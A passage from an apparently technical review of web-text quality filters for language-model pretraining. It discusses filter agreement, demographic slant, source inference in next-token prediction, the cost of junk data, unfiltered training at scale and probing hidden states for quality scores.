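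Another experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* does not fully support the paper's claim that filtering can beat training on high-quality data even when such data is plentiful. The team took the top 20% of web text under the OpenOrca classifier as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. The team then fitted a second classifier with the new set as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1% of text under that classifier reached 53.8%. The "high-quality" set is itself filtered web text, so the experiment compares the top 20% under one filter with the top 1% under another. Stricter selection alone might explain part of the gain.

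### The data-conditioning test

A score that doesn't measure resemblance might still measure something worth calling quality. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call data conditioning. Take a clean and a dirty body of text and train one model on each, with the same number of documents. The clean text is better conditioned if

*L*(θ_clean, dirty) ≤ *L*(θ_dirty, dirty)

where *L*(θ, dirty) is the loss on the dirty text of a model with parameters θ. In words, the model trained on clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as the model trained on dirty text does. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the clean model could never win, since the best preparation for a distribution is the distribution itself. It can win in practice because training is imperfect and some text is easier to learn from. A developer with enough clean text would then have no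 reason to train on the dirty text.

The team first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled. They shuffled the tokens within varying fractions of the documents to make corpora ranging from intact to fully scrambled. These corpora mostly passed the test, since models trained on less scrambled corpora generally predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on those corpora did. The exception was the fully intact corpus, which contains no shuffled text for a model to learn from. Scaling laws fitted to models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters predicted much the same pattern at larger sizes, though the effect shrank as the amount of training text grew.

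With OpenOrca as the reference set, the classifier's scores produced no such order. When the team divided web text into bands by score, a band of average scores was better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. On a quality scale, average text should rank above the bottom band but below the top one. Here, a model trained on average-scoring pages predicted the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on top-scoring pages did. The paper suggests this may be because the average-scoring pages are more diverse. More generally, it argues that the classifier's score tracks similarity of style or subject, and that training on one style doesn't reliably help with others.

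Data conditioning is a demanding standard, and developers could reasonably reject it. Textbooks might be excellent training material without making a model better at predicting forum posts. The failure was also found using only one reference set and fairly small models. Still, it is evidence against the simple view that a classifier's score runs from noise to clean text. Given how much scrambling affects prediction, a model might well have an internal scale of that kind, but it could match this filter's score poorly.

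### Topic, format and style

Topic and format account for much of the benefit of at least one widely used filter. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter changes the proportions of these categories, and reproducing those proportions produced up to 84% of the filter's benchmark gains. Tuning the proportions directly to improve two benchmarks matched FineWeb-Edu's overall performance.

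In the probing experiment from the first section, controlling for topic and format would therefore remove most of what makes the FineWeb-Edu score useful for training, if the upper end of the estimate is right. Without the control, a researcher might mistake a direction for "science explainer" for one that represents quality. But the 84% is a share of benchmark gains, and topic and format could explain a quite different share of the score's variation.

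The score also depends on how a page presents its content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* had a 72-billion-parameter language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. About 6% of the rewritten pages passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 after scoring 2 or less before rewriting. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

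A capable model that rewrites a messy web page will probably also fix errors and drop clutter, and a reader might agree that the new version teaches better. So the classifiers don't necessarily reward style over substance. The study's human ratings don't settle the question. Three annotators rated each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. This suggests that the Llama model's ratings are generous, but the researchers chose pages where rewriting had changed the classifier's score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

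FineWeb-Edu's criteria also tie the score to school-level material, so it mixes a page's quality with its intended audience. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) separates the two. It filters on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and labels pages by suitability for primary or secondary pupils for developers who want a particular audience.

### Whose writing scores highly

Before most of the current filters existed, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked whose writing filters score highly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, they argued that choosing reference text always involves a value judgement. Their example was GPT-3's filter, whose developers had cited Wikipedia as a source of high-quality text without explaining precisely what they meant by that. The team rebuilt the filter with Wikipedia, books and newswire as reference text, then ran it on US high school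 newspaper articles matched to demographic data by ZIP code and county. Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, as Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*.

School newspapers suit this question because they are all roughly the same type of publication. The same research also compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the scores did not correlate with whether a text was true or had won a Pulitzer Prize.

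Later audits looked at more filters and more kinds of writer. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined filters using self-descriptions from the websites of people and organisations. The filters shared some patterns but differed in others, depending on the method and the reference set. Part of the social slant came from subject matter, because a filter that scores some topics higher also favours people whose work involves those topics.

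Filters based on a language model's ratings have their own slants. With QuRating, Wettig and colleagues found that selecting for facts or required expertise suppressed pages associated with beauty therapists and quilters. Selecting for writing style suppressed pages associated with YouTubers and hackers, and selecting for educational value suppressed pages associated with bands, DJs and drummers. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence about GPT-3's filter, but it doesn't show that FineWeb-Edu or DCLM has the same slant.

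### How far filters agree

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a crawl from 2021. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, DCLM's alone picked 54.4%, FineWeb-Edu's alone picked 35.4%, and both picked 10.1%.

DCLM's classifier accepted about 11% of all the text in the team's data and 22% of the text FineWeb-Edu selected. The overlap is therefore about twice what would be expected by chance, but the two filters still select largely different corpora.

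Rank correlations cover the whole scale instead of just the top. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on several groups of languages and compared their scores on French pages with those of a classifier trained on French. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* compared classifiers on pages in many languages.

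| Scores compared | Pages | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| French classifier and Romance-language classifier, same reference collection | French | 0.89 | Turki and colleagues |
| French classifier and Nordic-language classifier, same reference collection | French | 0.88 | Turki and colleagues |
| French classifier and Romance classifier without French, larger reference collection | French | 0.71 | Turki and colleagues |
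| Share of a site's pages kept by GneissWeb, and Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers | Many languages | 0.53 to 0.54 | *Host-Aware Web Crawling* |
| Same share, and a fastText imitation of FineWeb-Edu | Many languages | 0.29 | *Host-Aware Web Crawling* |
| Same share, and DCLM | Many languages | −0.06 | *Host-Aware Web Crawling* |
| DCLM and Nemotron quality | Many languages | −0.46 | *Host-Aware Web Crawling* |

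Agreement is high between classifiers built the same way. The Nordic classifier was never trained on French, yet it ranked French pages almost as the French classifier did. Both used the same embedding model and drew their positive examples from the same datasets. Turki and colleagues take this as evidence for quality features that carry over between languages, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting formatting the reference datasets share. They attribute the lower figure of 0.71 to interference between closely related languages. But the classifier behind that figure also had extra reference data, including chat conversations and instructions based on Wikipedia, which could explain the drop just as well.

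The correlation of −0.46 between DCLM and Nemotron mostly reflects the pooling of languages, so it doesn't measure how well they agree on English text. About half of the websites in the sample were not in English. The median DCLM score was 0.29 for non-English sites and 0.0005 for English ones, while Nemotron's classifier scored English sites higher. DCLM may have favoured non-English sites because its negative examples had already passed an English-language filter. Foreign words would have been very rare among those examples, so even a few in the positive examples could have made the likelihood ratio large.

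Nvidia's *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) also compares a classifier with perplexity, and reports high agreement between them for documents at either end of the quality scale. Annotators labelled 25,000 web pages as high, medium or low quality, and a classifier trained on these labels reached 83% accuracy on held-out pages. The perplexity scores came from an n-gram model trained on high-quality sources.

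Differences in how quality was defined and perplexity was measured may explain why Sachdeva and colleagues, by contrast, found near-zero correlations between Ask-LLM and perplexity. The Nvidia annotators' instructions emphasised grammar, punctuation, complete sentences and coherence, and an n-gram model trained on edited text will assign low perplexity to pages with those properties. Ask-LLM's prompt covers usable knowledge as well as formatting, and Sachdeva and colleagues compared its scores with perplexity under models trained on the web itself.

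Parmar and colleagues also sorted pages from more than 90 crawls into 11 types, including boilerplate. Boilerplate and a miscellaneous category had by far the largest shares of low-quality pages. Under the annotation instructions, a high-quality page contains no boilerplate, and a page counts as low quality if boilerplate makes more than half of it useless. Pornographic and toxic text likewise went into both the miscellaneous type and the low-quality class by default. The result therefore shows that the quality classifier learned the annotation instructions, but it is weak evidence that boilerplate would score low under a filter with different instructions.

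Hand-written rules agree with classifiers even less. Su and colleagues applied a standard set of rules and a perplexity filter to text from 13 crawls, which cut it from 1,804 billion tokens to 1,380 billion, a loss of 24%. Among tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, the loss was still 18%. When the team exempted highly rated text from the rules, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 on MMLU, compared with 54.1 when the rules applied to everything.

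### When filtering goes too far

A score that only partly tracks usefulness should become less reliable when developers set a very high threshold. According to *AboutMe*, Leo Gao found in 2021 that discarding too much text with the quality filter for the Pile, an open training corpus, can make a model worse at downstream tasks. The likelihood ratio offers one possible explanation. As the threshold rises, the remaining text becomes less like the ordinary web, and at some point this makes it narrower rather than better.

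Later work has not found a general point at which stricter filtering starts to lower accuracy. In DCLM's tests, keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. For four of the five reference sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, accuracy generally improved as the filter got stricter, and only the mathematical one showed a clear dip. After allowing for noise, they also found no clear relationship between the best cut-off and the amount of computation. The safe level of filtering seems to depend on the reference set and the benchmark.

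It also depends on how much text the developer needs. Su and colleagues point out that about 80% of the text left in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu after filtering is near-duplicates. They estimate that DCLM has only 1 trillion unique tokens and FineWeb-Edu has 0.2 trillion. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat this text many times, and repetition helps less after about four passes.

To make use of the disagreement between filters, they ranked every page with three classifiers and gave it the best of its three ranks, so a page needed a high score from only one. With this method, 25% of the text counted as high quality, compared with 9 to 14% for the individual classifiers. After a trillion tokens of training, 8-billion-parameter models averaged 59.4 on nine benchmarks with the combined selection and 58.0 to 58.4 with the individual ones.

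The differences in benchmark score are small, but the larger selection was no worse. If only one of the classifiers had measured quality correctly, adding the pages the others selected should have diluted the data and lowered the scores. It seems more likely that each classifier selected useful pages that the others missed.

The filters don't share a single notion of quality that a model's internal states could match, so any comparison has to specify the filter, the reference set or rating instructions behind it, and the pages it scored. A probe that recovers FineWeb-Edu's score from a model's hidden states gives little evidence about whether DCLM's score is there too, because the two filters select mostly different pages. The most informative experiment would score the same English pages with several filters, train a probe on each filter's scores, and compare the probes within a single topic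 and format.

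## Why would predicting the next word teach a model about quality?

A developer may use a filter to choose pretraining documents, but the model receives only their text, without quality scores. Training rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the next token, so it would learn to represent quality only if that helped with prediction. It plausibly would, because the web mixes many kinds of page, and the kind of page affects which words are likely.

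### The value of knowing the source

Suppose every document comes from one of several sources, such as encyclopedia articles, online shops or spam. A predictor that has seen the first *t* tokens, but doesn't know the source *s*, does best on average with

*p*(*xₜ₊₁* | *x*₁…*xₜ*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *x*₁…*xₜ*) · *p*(*xₜ₊₁* | *s*, *x*₁…*xₜ*)

This averages the predictions suited to each source. The weights are posterior probabilities, meaning the probability of each source after taking the text so far into account:

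P(*s* | *x*₁…*xₜ*) ∝ P(*s*) · *p*(*x*₁…*xₜ* | *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the share of documents that come from source *s*. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) describes the result as weighting each possible generator by how well it explains the tokens seen so far. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) explains why training should push a model towards this weighted average. The expected loss of any predictor *Q* equals the loss of the weighted average plus KL(average ‖ *Q*), a measure of how far *Q* is from the average. The KL term is zero only if the two agree, so every other predictor has a higher loss.

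For example, take two equally common sources. After the word "basalt", spam pages continue with "tiles" with probability 0.6, and encyclopedia pages do so with probability 0.1. Assume that the remaining words have the same relative frequencies in both. A predictor that can't tell the sources apart should give "tiles" a probability of 0.35. With H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1−*p*) ln(1−*p*), the part of the expected loss that depends on this choice is

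- source unknown: H(0.35) ≈ 0.647 nats
- source known: ½ H(0.6) + ½ H(0.1) ≈ 0.499 nats

A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Knowing the source saves about 0.148 nats on average.

The predictor can get most of this saving from the text itself. Suppose it has read ten tokens, each 1.5 times as likely on a spam page as on an encyclopedia page. The odds of spam are then 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, which raises the probability of spam from 0.5 to about 0.98. The predictor now gives "tiles" a probability of 0.59, and a source label would save only another 0.009 nats.

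A predictor that keeps updating its weights on two equally common sources loses at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on average over a whole document, compared with one that knows the source. A predictor that never updates loses 0.148 nats every time such a choice comes up, which adds up to more than 0.69 nats after five choices. The pressure to track the source is therefore strongest for long documents whose source affects many words.

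These weights are closely related to the scores of classifier-based quality filters. The ideal classifier in the previous section scores a document by the posterior probability that it came from the reference set. A perfect predictor of an equal mixture of the two collections would therefore predict as if it weighted the collections by that score.

But real training text is not such a mixture. The instructions and explanations that DCLM uses as positive examples may be a tiny part of a model's pretraining data, or absent from it. Learning to distinguish two kinds of text helps a model predict the next word only if its own training text contains both. If strict filtering has removed most of the spam, learning to recognise spam helps very little.

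### Do trained models track the source?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that pretrained models implicitly infer a hidden concept behind the text when they predict. Feder and Urbanke quantified a version of this idea. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from three families of random process, all using the same number of symbols, 64. In one family, each symbol stood for a pair of values that evolved independently. In the other two, each symbol had its own probabilities for what came next, and in one of these, certain symbols were also more common throughout the sequence. Every sequence had fresh parameters and no label showing which family it came from.

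Artificial data lets researchers compute the best possible prediction. After four symbols, two-layer models were about 0.02 bits per token worse than the ideal weighted average, and four-layer models were 0.003 to 0.005 bits worse. For comparison, uncertainty about the family added a total of 0.18 bits to the ideal predictor's loss over the first four predictions.

Feder and Urbanke also tested models on sequences that broke the rules of their training data. One model was trained only on processes that stay the same throughout a sequence. The researchers replaced both parts of the process after 256 tokens, and at token 1,024 the change was still adding about 0.35 bits per token to the model's loss. The ideal predictor for the training data adapts just as slowly, since it is also based on the assumption that nothing changes. A page that switches from an article to a cookie notice poses a similar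 problem, but a model trained on web pages has seen many such switches and can learn to account for them.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich found that this kind of inference can extend to sources absent from a model's training data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model only on sequences from random artificial processes, with a new process for each sequence. They then froze its weights and tested it on Wikipedia text in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. So a model trained on filtered text might still adapt to spam, but a million bytes is far longer than a web page.

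These experiments measure the networks' predictions, so they don't show how the networks produce them. Feder and Urbanke's models had at most 26 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that matching the ideal loss doesn't establish that a network computes the posterior. A network might make similar predictions from many local cues without representing the source as a whole.

### Where quality predicts words

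If this argument is right, models will track quality only to the extent that it helps them predict words. Recognising spam should help, since a reader who has seen "cheap basalt tiles" three times and recognised the page as a sales pitch can guess much of what follows. Bad grammar early in a text probably also makes more bad grammar likely later. Boilerplate such as a cookie notice is even easier to continue, but a model may have memorised the wording without having any general notion of boilerplate.

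It is less clear that predicting the next word teaches a model about educational value. A clear explanation of basalt and a muddled one share most of their vocabulary, so telling them apart may improve predictions little once the model has picked up the topic and format. Other properties help greatly with prediction but have nothing to do with quality. Language is the clearest example, since mistaking French for English would make almost every prediction wrong.

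Researchers have studied the same incentive with truth in place of quality. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that uses the first statement to infer whether the sequence is truthful can lower its loss on the second attribute by up to the binary entropy of ρ, which is largest when half the sequences are truthful. The models first memorised the correct attributes. With further training, their hidden states began to separate true sequences from false ones along a linear direction, which a linear probe can detect.

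In this artificial data, one false statement guarantees that the next attribute is random. Real text gives a much weaker signal. In a corpus of news articles labeled for whether events happened, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.09% of event mentions were labeled certainly false. Two mentions from the same article both had that label 0.09% of the time, compared with an expected 0.044% if they were independent. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that knowing one event's status gives less than a thousandth of a bit of information about another's. The labels also describe how a text presents an event, so "certainly false" includes events that an article correctly reports as not having happened. The study shows how an incentive can create a linear direction, but its news data doesn't establish that the incentive is strong.

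For example, the false figure for silica in the basalt paragraph would affect a model's later predictions if encyclopedic pages with one wrong number tended to have others, and if the model had learned the right numbers well enough to detect the error. Even then, it would change the predictions for only a few tokens.

### What junk costs a small model

Limited capacity is another reason for a model to separate useful text from junk. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies, each giving facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer, and estimated how many bits of this knowledge each model stored. When the training data contained no junk, a model trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

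In the junk experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so the training run was eight times as long as it would have been without the junk. The junk was as fluent and informative as the useful text, and its only defect was that each person rarely appeared. In one configuration, the average person in the junk pool appeared 0.2 times, so the model had almost no chance to learn about them.

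| Text mixed with the useful biographies | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to 100 exposures without junk |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from a pool of 100 million people | 100 | 20 times less |
| Same | 300 | 3 times less |
| Same | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| Same | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| Biographies of 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | No loss |
| Pool of 100 million, special token before useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
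| Same | 300 | No loss |

The special token stands in for a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of a page. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritise them. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment made the task very easy because one token marked all the useful text and none of the junk, whereas real domains contain both good and bad pages.

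In terms of the mixture argument, the token identifies the source before the biography begins. Without it, only the person's name distinguishes a useful biography from a junk one, because the wording is the same. The token plausibly helps by letting the model make vague predictions for junk without disturbing the precise ones it has stored for useful people. Allen-Zhu and Li did not look inside the models to check.

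The repeated biographies of a thousand people took up little of the model's capacity, however often they appeared. Boilerplate such as a cookie notice that recurs millions of times should therefore waste computation more than capacity.

Later work suggests that the damage comes more from competition for capacity than from low quality. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages rated highly for educational value. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily above 30%. At a fifth, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The team's explanation is that the capacity of a model of limited size goes to whatever lowers the loss most,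 and below some threshold, learning the biographies lowers it less than learning more of the web pages.

Extra training had largely solved the problem in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, perhaps because their junk contained almost nothing learnable, while real web text always offers more to learn. A 70-million-parameter model used more of its capacity on highly rated web pages than on the biographies, which it learned poorly, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did when trained alongside junk. How a model divides its capacity among texts need not match any filter's ratings.

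### Training on everything

If bad text harms small models because they lack capacity, large models should be able to learn from it with little harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far this holds. They applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it does | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
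| Stop words | Requires at least two common English function words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Drops documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Requires a high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Combines these with other rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and the fastText quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained separate models on the full pool and on each filtered version, varying model size and training length. Across the study, models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Longer runs repeated the same text many times. They scored each model by its average loss on three other collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic educational texts. The first two are filtered web text, so the test did not favour models that were good at predicting junk.

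The full, unfiltered pool was the worst choice when little computation was available, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. Larger models reached that point earlier. The best loss from training on the pool was 3.37, with a 1-billion-parameter model. For the 15-million-parameter model, the researchers saw no sign that the pool would ever overtake the four looser filters.

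Strict filters are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the pool is small. DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens repeats them around 700 times, compared with 15 times for the full pool. Mohri and colleagues compared the best result for each dataset, so filtered datasets weren't penalized for repetition after results stopped improving. The full pool also gave better results than 100 million tokens filtered to the DCLM-Baseline standard. The experiment shows that once a large model has learned what it can from the text a filter keeps, training on the discarded text helps more than another pass over the same pages. It doesn't show that a discarded page is as useful as a kept one.

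In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found both sides of this trade-off in models with 80 million active parameters. When they repeated all datasets equally often, a larger share of unfiltered text always gave worse results. But one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text. They expect an intermediate filter to beat both. They also found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, more than it harms ordinary models. Mohri and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models.

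### Shuffled words and random strings

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the pool. For the first, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took additional Common Crawl documents and put the words in random order, which removes the grammar but keeps information about which words occur together.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of shuffled documents or random strings added, but the gap shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled documents did better than the model trained on the original pool alone after about 11 billion tokens, even with several times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, eight times the size of the pool, which was still improving but had not caught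 up when training ended. Models trained with added random strings mostly came close to the model trained on the pool alone but did not beat it. A 20% dose of random strings did slightly better, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

The mixture argument implies that junk this easy to recognise should do little harm. Suppose there are two shuffled documents for every ordinary one. An ideal predictor then gives any ordinary document at least a third of the probability it would have given without the shuffled text, so its total loss on the document rises by at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats. For a 1,000-token document, that is about 0.001 nats per token. What the model learns about vocabulary from the shuffled text could easily reduce the loss by more than that.

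Almost all of this added loss should fall on the first few words, before there is enough text to identify what kind it is. Mohri and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 330-million-parameter model trained on two parts shuffled text to one part ordinary text. It had a lower average loss on ordinary documents than the model trained on the pool alone, but the advantage disappeared on the first token, where no earlier text could indicate whether the document was shuffled. They don't expect larger models to solve this problem.

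This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on what kind of document it is reading, but weaker evidence of a signal for quality. Shuffled text is about as easy to detect as text in a foreign language, because a few consecutive words are usually enough. A model would need far more text to tell apart two basalt articles of different quality, if it could do so at all.

The limit also helps interpret an earlier experiment. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. When 20% of the data was noise, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. They explain this by assuming that clean text and noise never share an opening passage, so learning to predict one needn't change predictions for the other.

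But 1% is much more than uncertainty about the source can explain. For a 20% share, that uncertainty can account for at most −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats per document. Models of this size typically have a loss of around 3 nats per token, so 1% comes to roughly 30 nats over 1,000 tokens. Less training time on clean text probably explains some of the difference, since Ru and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text.

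Some bad text is hard to recognise. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn the wrong answer if enough otherwise normal-looking documents give Copenhagen as the capital of France. To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and used a language model to judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 documents supported an answer, while 0 to 0.23 contradicted it. This is reassuring about well-known facts with distinctive keywords, but the researchers describe the study as very brief, and it covers little of what people get wrong online.

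### Do large models handle junk separately?

To explain their results, Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large transformer processes bad text using components that don't interact with those it uses for good text, and that a small one lacks the capacity to separate them. They support this with a theorem about a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank *r* is the number of independent patterns the matrix can represent.

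In their set-up, data comes from *k* tasks whose inputs occupy entirely separate directions. Each task has its own one-pattern rule for turning inputs into outputs. The smallest achievable error is

error = Σ_{*j* > *r*} σⱼ² + noise

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the strength of the patterns in the combined problem. A pattern is stronger if its task is more common or has larger outputs. If the rank is at least the number of patterns, the sum is empty and the tasks don't interfere with each other at all. If it is lower, the model loses the weakest patterns.

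Suppose a junk task makes up 80% of the data and a useful task makes up 20%, and the two tasks are otherwise equally strong and have unrelated outputs. Then σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.2. A rank-2 model learns both tasks perfectly apart from noise. A rank-1 model learns only the junk task, and its extra error of 0.2 comes entirely from the useful task. This reproduces the difference between large and small models.

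However, the theorem assumes that junk and useful inputs never overlap, so the input itself always reveals the task. A language model has to infer the task from words that appear in both kinds of text, and the proof doesn't cover how it would do so. The experiments don't show this either, because Mohri and colleagues measured losses and benchmark scores without examining hidden states or disabling any component. A large model could instead process all text with the same components and adjust its predictions according to context. Mohri and colleagues also mention that junk could help the model because varied text reduces overfitting.

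Researchers could test this conjecture by identifying the components that are most active on shuffled documents, disabling them, and measuring the loss on both shuffled and ordinary text. If the routes are separate, predictions for ordinary text should hardly change. Even that result would show only that the model separates ordinary pages from obvious junk. The model might still not represent the finer grades that a filter assigns.

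### How much computation would make filters unnecessary?

In practice, current developers would need far more compute than they have. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. As the pool grew, unfiltered text took longer to outperform RefinedWeb. With the 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten over the largest. With the 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never outperformed RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

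They then extrapolated to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's full collection under two assumptions about how developers would scale up. One fixed training tokens per parameter at 600, and the other fixed the number of passes at four. Both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimated that the largest current pretraining runs use around 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less.

The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance because they imply models of very different sizes. Under the usual approximation that training takes six operations per parameter per token, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the data, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also goes from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. It covers only RefinedWeb's rules, so we can't use it to predict when a quality classifier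 would stop being useful. Filtering is clearly still useful at today's training scales.

### When labels replace inference

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labelling the source of training text can make a model represent sources worse, even if the model benefits from inferring the source. Developers have tried such labels on real web text, for instance by putting a page's address before its content, but the researchers used artificial languages so that they would know the true source.

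The researchers generated sequences from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for expanding one symbol into several. Each sequence went through five rounds of expansion, and each round used one of two rule sets, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers with zero, one, three or five labels at the start of a sequence naming the rule sets. Half of the training sequences had blank tokens in place of the labels, so the models also trained on unlabelled text.

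Higuchi and colleagues then fitted linear probes to test whether hidden states revealed the rule sets when there were no labels. After five tokens, the probes performed around chance for models trained with three or five labels, but clearly better for the model trained with none. After 50 to 100 tokens, the difference largely disappeared.

They also gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table shows the share of grammatical continuations.

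| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation and *j* the labels, then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ *p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) · *p*(*j* | *x*)

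Labels make the first factor easier to learn, since the model can learn each grammar separately. But they give the model less practice with the second factor, the posterior from the start of this section. A long prompt makes the grammar obvious, so that lack of practice no longer matters and the better knowledge of each grammar can help.

The next-token losses don't fit this explanation well. Without labels at test time, the four models' losses differed by at most 0.0005 at every position the team checked. If some models had failed to infer the grammar early in the sequence, and the grammar helped predict the next token, their loss there should have been higher. Perhaps knowing the grammar barely improved prediction at those positions, so training did little to make the models infer it. But then it is unclear why the continuations were so much worse. Short prompts also allow few distinct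 starting points, so a handful of bad continuations may account for the extreme scores in the first column.

Models with the same average loss differed greatly in how easily a probe could decode the source from the first few tokens. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can decode the source, and it may not guarantee that a probe can decode a filter's score either.

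## Can a filter's score be read from a model's hidden states?

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond URLs*, in which Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on FineWeb-Edu and then fitted probes to predict the corpus's quality score. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that its classifier rated 3 or higher out of 5 for educational value, so the probes had to distinguish good pages from better ones.

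### A probe for educational value

Every model had 1.5 billion parameters in 16 layers and trained on 100 billion tokens. To test a model, Fan and colleagues took 15,000 documents from the corpus, 5,000 for each of the scores 3, 4 and 5, and followed these steps:

1. Run the model on the first 100 tokens of each document.
2. Save each layer's hidden state at the last of those tokens.
3. For each layer, train a three-layer network to predict the score from the hidden state, using 90% of the documents.
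4. Measure its accuracy on the other 1,500 documents.

Guessing would be right one time in three. A probe could reach two in three by identifying every 5 and guessing between 3 and 4, so that accuracy wouldn't show that the probe can tell 3s from 4s. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic for two reasons. The scores are rounded, so a page at 3.49 counts as a 3 and a page at 3.51 as a 4. They are also based on the whole document, while the hidden state reflects only about the first 75 words.

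Probes were least accurate on the standard model, which trained on text alone, at the intermediate layer the team used for comparison. They were most accurate on models that also received each page's web address, or a fine-grained version of its quality score, during training. A probe can't do reliably worse than guessing, so the models with higher probe accuracy than the standard one must contain some information about the score.

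Probes can also decode the score from models that weren't trained for this experiment. The team ran the same probes on Qwen2.5, a family of public models from Alibaba. The probes were more accurate on a Qwen model of comparable size than on the team's own models, and more accurate still on a version with 7 billion parameters. More capable models therefore seem to make the score easier to decode, although a larger model's hidden states also contain more numbers for a probe to work with.

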